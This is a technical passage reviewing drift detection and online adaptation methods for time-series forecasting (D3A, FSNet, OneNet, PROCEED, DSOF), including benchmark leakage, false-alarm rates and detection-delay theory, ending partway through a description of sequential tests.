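Zhang and colleagues added D3A to a temporal convolutional network (TCN) that takes a small training step after each forecast, and to two earlier methods for online updating, FSNet and OneNet, the second of which several of the same researchers had designed. They used two data sets of electricity transformer readings, two of weather, one of road traffic, and ECL, which records the electricity use of 321 customers. The models used the first quarter of each series for initial training and then predicted the next 1, 24 or 48 values from the last 60. The table gives the MSE averaged over all data sets and horizons, except in the last column, which leaves out ECL.

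| Model | Alone | With D3A | Change | Change without ECL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCN | 1.831 | 1.034 | −44% | −16% |
| FSNet | 1.179 | 0.786 | −33% | −7% |
| OneNet | 0.735 | 0.608 | −17% | −4% |

On ECL, D3A cut the TCN's error for 48-step forecasts from 11.5 to 5.5. But errors on ECL are so much bigger than on the other data sets that ECL alone accounts for about 93% of the TCN's average gain. They are probably so big because the researchers scaled each series by its mean and standard deviation in the first quarter, so customers whose use started low and later grew have very large scaled errors. On one of the weather data sets, D3A made the TCN's 24-step and 48-step forecasts 7% to 8% worse. The OneNet figure needs a small correction, because its 18 individual results average 0.716, which makes the gain 15%.

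These results assume that the true values for the whole horizon arrive before the next forecast. With realistic delays, every model's errors were much larger, although D3A still reduced the average errors.

The D3A figures are also from 2024, and the methods it was compared with date from 2023 or earlier. Many newer methods adjust the model as data arrive, without a separate alarm. PROCEED, from *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2024), estimates the drift between the latest training samples and the current input, and changes the model's parameters before it makes the forecast. *Learning to Extrapolate and Adjust* handles slow long-term changes and sudden short-term ones with separate modules. *DeepBooTS* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the network itself less sensitive to drift by having each block correct the errors of the blocks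 before it. *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports lower errors than PROCEED and three other methods on five benchmarks, but it does not include D3A in the comparison, so D3A's rank among current methods is unclear.

### The flaw in D3A's test

D3A's score divides by the wrong standard error. The numerator compares the mean of the latest $w$ losses with the mean of all $n$. If the losses are independent and nothing has changed, the variance of that difference is

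$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1w-\frac1n\right),$$

which depends mainly on the short window. The score divides by $\sigma/\sqrt n$, the standard error of a mean of $n$ losses. Its true variance is therefore $n/w-1$, where a standard normal score would have a variance of 1.

Suppose the list holds 200 losses with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the latest 16 average 1.1. D3A's score is $0.1/0.035=2.8$, well above 1.96, the usual threshold for a 5% two-sided test. With the correct standard error of 0.12, the score is 0.8, and a rise at least that large happens by chance about 20% of the time.

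The following rates were calculated from the published algorithm, assuming independent, normally distributed losses and a window of 16. Zhang and colleagues do not report them.

| Stored losses | Standard deviation of the score | Chance of exceeding 1.96 with no drift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.5 | below 0.01% |
| 32 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 80 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 160 | 3.0 | 26% |
| 1,600 | 9.9 | 42% |

The test has its intended error rate only when the list holds exactly 32 losses. Just after a reset it is far too strict, and later it becomes far too lenient.

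In practice the list would rarely reach 1,600 losses, because each alarm empties it. Even if the program checked only every 16th step, it would raise a false alarm within 112 steps (less than five days of hourly load) about 58% of the time. D3A checks at every step, so the true figure is higher. Neighboring losses are also similar, since two 48-step forecasts made one step apart share 47 of their 48 targets, and this raises the figure further.

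A D3A alarm is therefore weak evidence that anything has changed. The method can still improve forecasts, because a false alarm only leads to some extra training on recent data. But the error reductions don't show that the detector triggered this training at the right times.

### What the ablations show

An ablation is an experiment that removes or varies one part of a method to measure its effect. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$, the size of the memory and the alarm threshold. Lowering the threshold made the network retrain more often but did not consistently improve the forecasts, so the timing or the choice of data may matter. But they never switched the detector off or compared D3A with a model that received the same amount of tuning at fixed intervals, so the ablations don't show how much of the effect comes from the detector and how much from the extra training. *Adaptive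 Fine-Tuning via Pattern Specialization for Deep Time Series Forecasting* (2025) includes such a control in its experiments on 113 series, a version that retrains after every tenth of the test data.

*Multi-Grained Spatial-Temporal Feature Complementarity for Accurate Online Cellular Traffic Prediction* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating the two effects. Its forecaster, MGSTC, predicts mobile-phone network traffic 60 steps ahead from the last 128 steps and uses the same kind of detector as D3A. When there is no alarm, MGSTC takes one gentle training step on the newest sample and some recent ones from a buffer of 100. After an alarm, it trains for several rounds on the buffer and on noisy samples from a store of 256 older ones. Like D3A's detector, MGSTC's divides by a standard error based on all the losses in the buffer, so its alarms have the same weakness.

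Fu and colleagues report the MSE of a model that never updates after its initial training, of one that makes only the gentle updates and of the complete method:

| Network data | Never updated | Gentle updates only | Gentle updates and alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan | 0.291 | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Taiwan | 0.359 | 0.325 | 0.315 |
| AIIA, three regions | 0.408 | 0.401 | 0.393 |
| Bihar | 1.065 | 1.064 | 1.049 |

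The updates after alarms lowered the error by 1.4% to 3.1%. In Milan and Taiwan, the gentle updates produced about three-quarters of the total improvement. In Bihar, they produced almost none, but the total was only 1.5%. Adding noise to the older samples made a difference of 0.3% to 1.3%. Removing the alarms also removed the extra training, so this experiment doesn't show whether the alarms came at better times than a schedule would have chosen. The complete method was the slowest of the online methods, taking about 160 seconds per forecast on the Milan data, which is acceptable when new readings arrive every ten minutes.

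Well-known detectors cannot easily replace these tests. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), which forecasts cloud workloads, triggering updates with ADWIN, DDM or Page-Hinkley worked no better than never adapting.

### Retraining when predictions stop being valid

Statisticians have designed tests that control false alarms more carefully. Steland (2023), in *Online Detection of Changes in Moment–Based Projections*, proposes retraining a network only when its predictions are no longer valid, in order to save computation. His main detector follows the network's own predictions and needs no true values. Let $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_m$ be the predictions on a training sample of size $m$. After $k$ further predictions, the detector computes

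$$Q(m,k)=\left|\sum_{i=m+1}^{m+k}\hat y_i^2-\frac km\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat y_j^2\right|,$$

the difference between the sum of the new squared predictions and the sum that the training sample would lead one to expect. It raises an alarm when

$$Q(m,k)>c\,\hat\sigma\sqrt m\left(1+\frac km\right)\left(\frac{k}{m+k}\right)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a setting between 0 and 1/2. The estimate $\hat\sigma$ allows for dependence between neighboring observations, which D3A's test ignores. For large training samples, the constant $c$ keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at a chosen level, such as 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. An ordinary CUSUM, by contrast, is certain to raise one eventually.

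The drawback of that guarantee is a threshold that grows with time. With $m=1{,}000$ and $\gamma=0$, $c$ is about 2.24 for a 5% risk. Ignoring noise, if the average squared prediction rises by $0.5\hat\sigma$ after 1,000 steps, the alarm comes about 330 steps later. If the same rise happens after 10,000 steps, the delay is about 1,820 steps.

Steland tested the idea on artificial data with a tiny network with three hidden layers. The input distribution changed at step 2,000, and the relation between inputs and target changed at step 4,000. The detector that monitors the network's predictions raised an alarm 117 steps after the first change and did not react to the second. A second version, which monitors the network's errors and so needs the true values, raised its only alarm 508 steps after the relation changed. Neither raised a false alarm. In a larger simulation with input shifts of three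 sizes, the detectors that monitor predictions found 54% to 84% of the changes, with average delays of 385 to 1,041 steps.

For a load forecaster, the detector on predictions, like an input monitor, reacts to a harmless hot July and can miss rooftop solar. Only the detector on errors tests whether the predictions are still valid, but a delay of 508 hourly readings is three weeks. Steland then discards everything before the alarm and collects 1,000 new observations for retraining, which would take another six weeks.

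### When errors arrive late

An operator can start checking a 24-hour forecast before all 24 hours have passed, which weakens the standard objection that true values arrive too late for monitoring errors. An error of 30 megawatts might be ordinary for the 24th hour but three times the usual size for the first. If the operator divides each error by the usual error for that many hours ahead, the detector can process the errors hour by hour.

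Input monitors often get no earlier evidence of a change than error monitors, because the first changed load reading reaches both at the same time, as in the rooftop solar example. An input monitor gets evidence earlier only if the change appears first in an input other than past load, such as the weather forecast, or if the horizon is long.

A few errors can also be enough to justify correcting a forecast. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, argue that a run of growing one-step errors with the same sign most likely comes from a sudden shift. Their example is British inflation, which rose from mid-2021 to over 9% in 2022 while the Bank of England's forecasts went badly wrong. They correct the next forecasts by a constant and then test whether the errors reflect outliers, a change in level or a break in the trend. A load operator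 could add the smelter's 200 megawatts to each forecast in the same way, long before there is enough data to retrain the network.

An earlier alarm would not speed up retraining, because the load operator has to wait 384 hours for the first complete training pair from the new regime. But an early warning from monitoring the inputs could lead the operator to keep more power plants in reserve during the wait.

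The objection is much stronger for the cellular network, where the model forecasts 180 days ahead. The operator could train a companion model on the same data to predict one day ahead and monitor its errors instead. Those errors would reveal a sudden change in traffic within days. But this approach could easily miss a slightly faster growth rate, which hardly affects tomorrow's traffic but adds up to a large error over six months.

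## The case for adapting without a detector

Rooftop panels, electric cars and new customers change a district's electricity load a little every week. Because the change is continuous, there is no single date for a detector to find and no stable period to use as a reference window. An operator who regards such change as normal can skip drift detection and adjust the model at every step.

### Tracking a moving target

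In *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation*, Jesse Read argues for adapting without a detector. He treats drift as change in $\theta_t$, the parameters of the correct model at time $t$. A detector raises an alarm only once the errors have grown, and by then the model may have made many biased predictions. Resetting the model removes the bias, but the new model has high variance because it has trained on only the few samples since the reset. If drift continues, resets become increasingly frequent, and engineers build ever larger ensembles to average out the resulting variance.

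Read proposes to forecast $\theta_t$ itself. The simplest forecast of its next value is the current estimate after one gradient step on the newest error $E_t$:

$$\hat\theta_{t+1}=\hat\theta_t-\lambda\nabla E_t(\hat\theta_t).$$

In ordinary training, engineers shrink the learning rate $\lambda$ toward zero so that the model converges. On a data stream, the learning rate has to stay well above zero, or the model reacts more and more slowly and gets stuck in one regime.

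Suppose new panels lower a district's noon load by 0.5 megawatts a day, and the noon forecasts also have random errors with a standard deviation of 20 megawatts. A program corrects each forecast by an offset, which it moves by a tenth of the latest error every day. The offset settles at an average of $0.5/0.1=5$ megawatts behind the correction needed, and noise makes it vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 megawatts, so its root mean square error is 6.8 megawatts. If the operator instead uses a CUSUM detector with an allowance of 10 megawatts and a threshold of 100, and corrects the offset fully at each alarm, then, ignoring noise, the alarm comes on day 40, when the forecasts are 20 megawatts too high. The cycle then repeats, with a root mean square error of 11.5 megawatts.

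An alarm also doesn't show how to change the model. Lifan Zhao and Yanyan Shen make this point in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting* and replace the detector's single number with a vector that describes the drift's direction and size.

Continuous adaptation needs no alarm threshold, but the operator has to choose a learning rate. If the program moved the offset by half of each error, the lag would shrink to 1 megawatt, but the wandering would grow to 11.5 megawatts. If it moved the offset by a fiftieth of each error, the lag would be 25 megawatts.

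Even for sudden drift, which seems the natural case for a detector, Read argues that a full reset makes sense only if the old and new regimes have nothing in common. After the aluminum smelter connects, the district's daily cycle and response to cold weather stay the same, so a model that keeps its parameters retains what it learned about them.

Read's experiments support the policy mainly because it runs faster. On the Australian electricity data that Gama and colleagues used for DDM, a simple classifier updated by gradient steps was right 85.9% of the time. An ensemble of 100 decision trees with ADWIN detectors was right 86.2% of the time but took far longer to run. Read tested only classifiers and assumed that each true label arrives before the next prediction.

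### FSNet and OneNet

Deep networks are harder to update this way because training on one sample at a time is slow and noisy, and new patterns overwrite old ones. *Learning Fast and Slow for Online Time Series Forecasting* (Pham, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposed FSNet, which pairs a slowly learning convolutional network with parts that adapt quickly.

Each layer of the network has a small adapter. After a forecast, the program computes the gradient $g$ of the loss for each layer and adds it to a moving average, $\hat g\leftarrow\gamma\hat g+(1-\gamma)g$, because the gradient from a single sample fluctuates too much. The adapter turns this average into a few coefficients that rescale the layer's weights and outputs. Each layer also has a memory of 32 entries that stores past coefficients. When an old pattern returns, for instance at the start of the heating season, the program retrieves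 the two closest entries and blends them with the current coefficients.

The program uses the memory only after a large change. It keeps a second average $\hat g'$ that follows recent gradients more closely, and consults the memory when the two averages point in nearly opposite directions:

$$\cos(\hat g,\hat g')<-\tau.$$

This rule is a detector with a threshold, applied to gradients instead of errors, although Pham and colleagues write that FSNet "does not explicitly detect distribution shifts". Zhang and colleagues tested FSNet with $\gamma$ at 0.9 for the slow average and 0.3 for the fast one. With these settings, if a layer's gradient reversed completely, the fast average would reverse at the first step and the slow one at the seventh, so the rule would fire for the first six steps.

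OneNet combines a forecaster that predicts each series from its own past with one that models the relations between series, and it shifts weight toward whichever has done better. The basic rule multiplies each forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its latest loss, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the losses are steady at 0.2 and 0.6, and $\eta$ is 0.01. Starting from equal weights, the better forecaster has 60% of the weight after 100 forecasts and 88% after 500. If the two losses then swapped, the weights would need another 500 forecasts to become equal again. OneNet therefore adds a small learned block that corrects the weights faster.

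### When a benchmark reveals the answers

FSNet and OneNet looked strong partly because of how researchers tested them. In the usual benchmark, the model made a forecast, received the true values for the whole horizon, trained on them and moved on by one step. This is realistic for a one-step horizon, but with a 48-hour horizon it gives the model values from the future, a flaw called information leakage.

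| Time | With the leak | Without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | The model forecasts Monday 1 pm to Wednesday noon, then receives all 48 true values and trains on them. | The model makes the same forecast. The newest forecast it can fully train on dates from Saturday noon. |
| Monday 1 pm | It forecasts Monday 2 pm to Wednesday 1 pm, and has already trained on 47 of these 48 values. | It forecasts the same hours and has trained on none of them. It can check only the first hour of Monday's noon forecast. |
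| Wednesday noon | It forecasts Wednesday 1 pm to Friday noon, and has already trained on every value up to Friday 11 am. | It trains on Monday's noon forecast for the first time, then forecasts Wednesday 1 pm to Friday noon. |

With the leak, only the last hour of each forecast is new. Large updates do well because a model that memorizes the latest target values already has most of the values it must predict next. *Act Now* (2024), on forecasting for streaming data, describes the same flaw.

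Zhang and colleagues measured the effect when they tested D3A, their detection method. They repeated their experiments with delayed labels and without D3A:

| Model | MSE with the leak | MSE with delayed labels |
|---|---|---|
| TCN with simple updates | 1.831 | 3.478 |
| FSNet | 1.179 | 3.785 |
| OneNet | 0.735 | 1.856 |

With delayed labels, FSNet went from well ahead of the plain network to slightly behind it. The averages overstate the typical increase in error, because two of the six data sets, ETTh2 (hourly readings from an electricity transformer) and ECL, account for about 94% of FSNet's increase. On the other four, its error still roughly doubled, from 0.25 to 0.48. The test also changed how often the models trained as well as when the labels arrived, since with delayed labels they trained only once per horizon instead of at every step. A real system can train every hour on the newest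 input whose labels are complete. The version of OneNet tested took a plain average of its two forecasters, so the figures don't show how well the adaptive weights work.

To isolate the effect of the delay, Zhao and Shen updated each model at every step with one sample, and changed only whether that sample was the newest complete pair, $(X_{t-H},Y_{t-H})$, or the leaked pair, $(X_{t-1},Y_{t-1})$. Using the newest complete pair raised the MSE by 107% on average. On ETTm1, which has electrical transformer readings every 15 minutes, OneNet's error for 24 steps rose from 0.173 with the leaked pair to 1.335 with the newest complete pair. The error of PatchTST, a forecaster built on the same architecture as large language models, rose from 0.245 to 0.455. Zhao and Shen attribute OneNet's larger increase to its many parameters, which make it prone to overfitting the newest sample.

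In their results, a PatchTST that was never updated after its initial training had a lower MSE than FSNet and the standard OneNet in all 15 combinations of data set and horizon. The choice of network therefore mattered more than these two ways of updating it. This doesn't show that updating is useless, because PatchTST is a better network than the one inside FSNet and OneNet.

### Learning from incomplete forecasts

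Lau, Shao and Yeung (2025), in *Fast and Slow Streams for Online Time Series Forecasting Without Information Leakage*, rebuilt the benchmark so that a model never trains on a value before its forecast of that value is scored. They also proposed DSOF, a method for these conditions. A large "teacher" network makes a rough forecast, a small "student" network predicts the teacher's error, and the final forecast is the sum of the two.

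DSOF learns in two streams. In the slow stream, it waits for complete pairs, keeps the most recent ones in a buffer and trains both networks on random batches from it. In the fast stream, it uses each new value at once. At 1 pm on Monday, only the first of the 48 values that the model forecast at noon has arrived, so DSOF fills in the other 47 with the teacher's latest predictions and trains the student on the mixture. Each hour counts $\gamma$ times as much as the hour before it. With $\gamma=0.9$, the 24th hour would count about 9% as much as the first.

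Lau and colleagues compared DSOF with frozen models, which never updated after initial training, using seven networks, six data sets and horizons of 1, 24 and 48 steps. DSOF had the lower error in 118 of 126 comparisons. On ECL at 48 steps, its MSE was also at least 15% lower than that of three other methods of updating with delayed labels, with each of three networks as the teacher.

Both sets of figures favor updating because the frozen models trained on only the first quarter of each series and then had to predict the remaining three quarters. An operator who retrains once a year would not leave a model unchanged for that long. DSOF's advantage also disappeared when another group, Li and colleagues, ran it on PatchTST and iTransformer, a similar network. It did worse than the frozen network in 25 of 30 settings.

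### Estimating the drift before the labels arrive

PROCEED, the method of Zhao and Shen, starts from the observation that a model trained on the newest complete pair is still adapted to data from one horizon ago. It tries to close that gap with the current look-back window, which needs no labels. At each time $t$, the program does the following:

1. It recomputes the forecast for $X_{t-H}$ and takes one gradient step on its error, which gives the parameters $\theta_{t-H}$.
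2. One small network summarizes the pair $(X_{t-H},Y_{t-H})$ as a vector $c_{t-H}$, and another summarizes the current window $X_t$ as $c_t$. The estimated drift is $\delta=c_t-c_{t-H}$.
3. A generator turns $\delta$ into two short vectors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for each layer, and rescales the layer's weights: $\hat\theta_t=(\alpha^\top\beta)\odot\theta_{t-H}$, where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries.
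4. The model makes its forecast with $\hat\theta_t$, and the program then restores $\theta_{t-H}$.

A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, but the generator has to produce only 1,024 numbers for it. Zhao and Shen train the generator in advance on shuffled historical data, which creates many artificial drifts between samples from distant dates. A live stream often reaches states that never occurred in training, but they found that the changes between states had occurred there much more often. For example, a district's load may reach a record level through the same kind of rise it has gone through before.

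Removing the adjustment and keeping only the gradient step raised the MSE by 4.9% with PatchTST and by 7.3% with iTransformer, so part of PROCEED's benefit comes from the adjustment. But the adjustment depends on the current inputs, so, like an input monitor, it misses changes that don't appear in them. On the Monday when all the rooftop panels start working, the look-back window is still normal, so PROCEED gets no signal to adjust. *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting* criticizes online methods more generally for treating concept drift as a single phenomenon.

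PROCEED averages everything into one summary before it subtracts, so changes in different parts of the signal can cancel out. Unmix Drift, a later method that Li and colleagues proposed, splits the summaries of the current window and the latest complete pair into two learned components, which need not correspond to anything physical. It compares each component separately, then combines the differences.

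Suppose the components respond to the older data with strengths of 60 and 40, and to the current window with 90 and 30. Their shares change from 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.75 and 0.25, so the differences are $+0.15$ and $-0.15$, which average to zero. Unmix Drift gives more weight to the component with the larger relative change, which here is the first, at $|90-60|/(90+60)=0.20$ against $|30-40|/(30+40)=0.14$. If the weighting is fairly sharp (a softmax with a temperature of 0.1), the weights are 0.64 and 0.36, and the combined signal is $+0.04$. However, the method can miss a larger shift between the components. If the second component had fallen to 26.7 instead of 30, both relative changes would be 0.20 and the signal would be zero.

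Li and colleagues tested three networks on five data sets at horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps, all with delayed labels. Unmix Drift had a lower MSE than PROCEED in 44 of the 45 configurations, by 2.7% on average. That margin depends on how well they ran PROCEED. Their scores for FSNet, OneNet and the frozen networks match Zhao and Shen's exactly, but their PROCEED scores differ. Compared with Zhao and Shen's PROCEED scores, Unmix Drift has a lower MSE in only 28 configurations. In Li and colleagues' results, its largest gain over PROCEED is 12.0%, for the convolutional network on road traffic at 96 steps. For that network and data set, their PROCEED scores are identical to their DSOF scores at all three horizons, which may be a copying error. With Zhao and Shen's PROCEED score, the 12.0% gain would be 1.2%.

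Updates much simpler than Unmix Drift's achieve most of its improvement. With PatchTST, one ordinary gradient step on each newly completed input-target pair lowered the error in all 15 settings compared with the frozen network, by 7.9% on average. Unmix Drift lowered the error by another 4.5% on average, but did worse than the plain gradient step on ETTh2 at a forecast horizon of 96 steps.

### Small adapters and large pretrained forecasters

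Test-time adaptation leaves most or all of the deployed network unchanged and adjusts a small part of the system while it runs. TAFAS updates small linear adapters attached to a frozen forecaster. SOLID tunes only the final layer, using recent samples whose look-back windows resemble the current one. DynaTTA uses a gate to vary how strongly it adapts.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, argue that such methods depend to varying degrees on labels that a live system doesn't have yet. The charge does not fit every version, since SOLID as Zhao and Shen describe it uses only completed pairs. Their alternative, the $\delta$-Adapter, trains a small network $A$ before deployment to correct the frozen model's output:

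$$\tilde Y=F(X)+\delta A(F(X),X),\qquad |A|\le 1.$$

If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the load has a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, this correction can never exceed 10 megawatts. The bound makes the adapter safe, but it also prevents the adapter from fully correcting for a 200-megawatt smelter.

Updating may not be worth the trouble for large pretrained forecasters, which learn from many series and then predict new ones without further training. In *Think Before You Forecast*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) used six frozen forecasters, including the pretrained Chronos-2, on six data sets with four horizons and three random seeds, or 432 cases. The table gives each method's MSE relative to the frozen model.

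| Method | Relative MSE | Cases better than frozen |
|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | 1.002 | 166 of 432 |
| DynaTTA | 1.015 | 112 of 432 |
| SOLID | 1.019 | 2 of 432 |
| $\delta$-Adapter on the input | 0.981 | 251 of 432 |
| Combining many forecasts (their own method) | 0.936 | 420 of 432 |

On average, the three test-time methods had mean absolute errors 4% to 7% higher than leaving the model alone. The winning method also keeps the forecaster frozen. It produces many candidate forecasts, for instance by altering the inputs or retrieving similar stretches of history, and combines them with weights learned in advance. The researchers were testing rivals to their own method, and the averages pool all six forecasters, so they don't show how Chronos-2 alone compares with an updated model. Still, the results weaken the assumption that adapting at every step always helps.

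Pretrained models have their own leakage problem. *TS-Arena* (2025) points out that a model can learn about a test period from related series that cover the same dates. A forecaster trained on a neighboring district's load for 2021 has indirect information about that year's heat waves and holidays, even if it never saw the test district. *TS-Arena* proposes a platform where researchers register forecasts before the true values exist. Until such results accumulate, tests on old public records such as ECL, which ends in 2014, may overstate the accuracy of a frozen pretrained model, just as the revealed labels overstated FSNet's.

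### Noise, faults and computation

Updating at every step can make a model unstable. In leak-free tests by Lau and colleagues, plain gradient steps raised the MSE of traffic forecasts to about $10^{15}$ with a linear model and $10^{18}$ with FSNet. The forecasts were only one step ahead, so delayed labels can't explain the failure.

A likely cause is a step that was too large for some of the inputs. For a linear model with squared loss, one gradient step multiplies the error on that sample by $1-\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$. With 360 standardized hourly loads, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is about 360, so a learning rate of 0.001 shrinks the error to 64%. If a faulty meter multiplies the readings by ten, $\lVert x\rVert^2$ becomes 36,000 and the same step multiplies the error by −35. Limiting the size of each update prevents this but also slows the response to real changes.

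Delayed labels can also make the program overcorrect. Suppose the smelter adds 200 megawatts, and the program forecasts 48 hours ahead and moves an offset by 10% of each hourly error as it arrives. Every error in the first 48 hours comes from a forecast made before the first correction, so each is 200 megawatts. If the program uses these errors as they are, it adds 20 megawatts 48 times and the offset reaches 960 megawatts. If it first recomputes each old forecast with the current offset, as PROCEED does with its parameters, the offset reaches 199 megawatts in the same 48 hours.

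Even when its updates are stable, a program that always adapts will learn from a faulty meter or a double-counted substation as readily as from the added load of a new smelter. A detector's alarm at least gives an engineer a chance to check the data before the model changes. Without a detector, an operator still needs checks on incoming data and a saved copy of the model to restore if forecast errors grow.

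Adapting a load forecaster at every step takes little computation. With iTransformer on the 321 customers of ECL, Li and colleagues measured 16 milliseconds per step for a plain gradient update, 41 for PROCEED and 43 for Unmix Drift. At one step per hour, Unmix Drift would need about six minutes of computing a year. Computing time becomes a serious problem when readings arrive every few milliseconds, or when a company runs a separate model for each of many thousands of servers.

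## False alarms, missed changes and detection delay

A lower alarm threshold on the inputs or forecast errors brings earlier alarms but also more false ones, so an operator has to decide how many false alarms to accept. Statisticians have known the best achievable trade-off for independent data since 1971. Forecast errors depend on one another, which makes the trade-off worse and invalidates many standard thresholds.

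### Average run length and the shortest delay

The average run length is the mean number of steps until a detector raises an alarm on a stream that never changes. On hourly data, an average run length of 1,000 steps means a false alarm about every six weeks, though the gaps between false alarms vary widely. If a false alarm is equally likely at every step, the chance of at least one in the first 1,000 steps is 63%.

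Detection delay is the number of steps from the change point to the alarm. It depends partly on luck, because a CUSUM whose sum already stands at 3 when the change comes needs less new evidence than one that stands at 0. Gary Lorden therefore measured the average delay in the worst case, over all change times and all possible data before the change. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, survey his result and its successors. For a long run length $\gamma$, the shortest achievable delay is approximately

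$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D},$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions after and before the change. It equals the average amount that one sample after the change adds to the CUSUM's score. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models, explains the formula in terms of evidence: each new sample supplies $D$ nats on average, and a run length of $\gamma$ requires $\ln\gamma$ nats before the alarm.

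When the mean of normally distributed data shifts by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D=\delta^2/2$. For one false alarm per 1,000 steps, $\ln\gamma$ is 6.9, so a shift of one standard deviation ($D=0.5$) takes about 14 steps to detect and a shift of half a standard deviation ($D=0.125$) takes about 55. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 4.6 steps for the larger shift and 18 for the smaller one.

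The formula is exact only in the limit of very long run lengths. At 1,000 steps, a CUSUM tuned to the right shift detects the change sooner than the formula implies, and $(\ln(\gamma D)-1)/D$ is a closer approximation to its delay. The table compares both with a simple chart that raises an alarm whenever a single value exceeds the old mean by 3.09 standard deviations, which also gives one false alarm per 1,000 steps on average.

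| Shift in the mean | Lorden's formula | CUSUM | Single-value chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 14 steps | 10 steps | 55 steps |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 55 steps | 31 steps | 208 steps |

A monitor that scores only complete forecasts must also wait for the labels. With a 24-hour horizon, the first forecast made after the change can't be scored until 24 hours later, so a 14-hour detection delay can grow to 38 hours. The delay is usually shorter, because forecasts made shortly before the change cover some of the changed hours. For the cellular network, which has a 180-day horizon, the same calculation gives 194 days. A sudden jump in traffic would immediately increase the error of older forecasts, but a change in how today's readings relate to traffic six months later would take that long to detect.

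### Autocorrelation

A forecaster that underestimates load at 6 pm will probably do so again at 7 pm. Suppose neighboring errors have a correlation of 0.7, which shrinks by the same factor with each further hour. For a long window of $n$ errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variance of the window's mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+0.7}{1-0.7}\approx 5.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The standard deviation of the mean is therefore 2.4 times what it would be if the errors were independent. An operator who assumes independence and sets a one-sided limit at three standard deviations expects the mean to cross it about 0.1% of the time. The limit is actually only 1.26 true standard deviations away, so the mean crosses it about 10% of the time.

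Moving the limit out by a factor of 2.4 restores the false-alarm rate, but a change then has to be 2.4 times as large to cross it. Alternatively, subtracting 0.7 times the previous error from each error leaves independent remainders with a standard deviation of $0.71\sigma$. This also shrinks a lasting shift of $\sigma$ to $0.3\sigma$, or 0.42 standard deviations of the remainders. Lorden's formula then gives a delay of 78 steps instead of 14, and the closer approximation gives about 39 instead of 10. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an article on Lorden's work, notes that Lai extended the bound to dependent data in 1998, so a different detector would not recover much of this loss.

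Multi-step forecasts add a stronger dependence between scores because their targets overlap. Two 96-step forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 true values. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, prove that even if the forecaster is perfect and the noise independent, the scores of forecasts made $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $(96-k)/96$. Adding up these correlations shows that 96 consecutive scores estimate the average error about as precisely as one independent score would.

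### Many series, small samples

A retailer with 30,000 sales series and one false alarm per 1,000 days on each gets 30 false alarms a day. Cutting the total to one a day requires a run length of 30,000 days for each detector. By Lorden's formula, this raises the detection delay from 14 days to 21 for a shift of one standard deviation, and from 55 to 82 for a shift of half a standard deviation. The added delay is modest, but the operator can't check the new threshold against the history of a single series, because 30,000 days is 82 years, and pooling many series helps only if their errors are statistically similar.

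Common thresholds can be badly wrong on small samples. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, took a table of census records, drew a batch from it for each of 30 simulated days and compared every batch with the same table, so that every alarm was false. The population stability index had a threshold of 0.2. The last column refers to a classifier trained to tell the batch from the reference. The figures are days with a false alarm, averaged over five runs:

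| Samples per day | Stability index | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Singh reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features, reduced both false alarms and sensitivity. But the published tables show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction. Another detector in the comparison, maximum mean discrepancy, rarely raised a false alarm but also detected almost none of the drift that Singh added in a separate test.

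### Seasonal adjustment, calibration and cooldowns

Subtracting the previous week's reading for the same hour removes the daily and weekly cycles, but it also slows detection. The difference contains the noise of both readings, so its variance doubles if the noise is independent, and the delay for a shift of one standard deviation rises from 14 steps to 28. The shift also disappears from the differences after a week, because both readings then include it. Subtracting a long-term average for each hour of the week avoids both problems, as long as the operator doesn't keep updating the averages with drifted data.

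Calibration means running the detector on an old, stable stretch of the stream and raising the threshold until false alarms are rare enough. This accounts for the stream's autocorrelation without a formula, but it needs a lot of data. To estimate a run length of 1,000 hours from ten false alarms, the operator needs about 10,000 hours (14 months) of stable data, and few load series stay stable for that long. Even then, the estimate would be uncertain by about a third.

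Threshold formulas need less history but are easy to misapply. Ba points out that the stability index has one threshold formula for a reference so large that its sampling noise is negligible, and another for two samples of similar size. With five categories and equal samples, using the large-reference formula raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

A cooldown limits repeated alarms but does not prevent the first one. If the operator switches the detector off for 384 hours after each alarm, and a false alarm occurs on average after 1,000 hours of monitoring, the detector is off 28% of the time even when nothing has changed.

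### Sequential tests with guarantees

A 5% test limits the chance of a false alarm at a single check. An operator who repeats it at every step will eventually get one. Sequential tests instead limit false alarms over the whole period of monitoring. One common type, the conformal test martingale, works like a gambler who bets that the stream has changed:

1. For each new error, compute the share $p$ of earlier errors that were at least as large.
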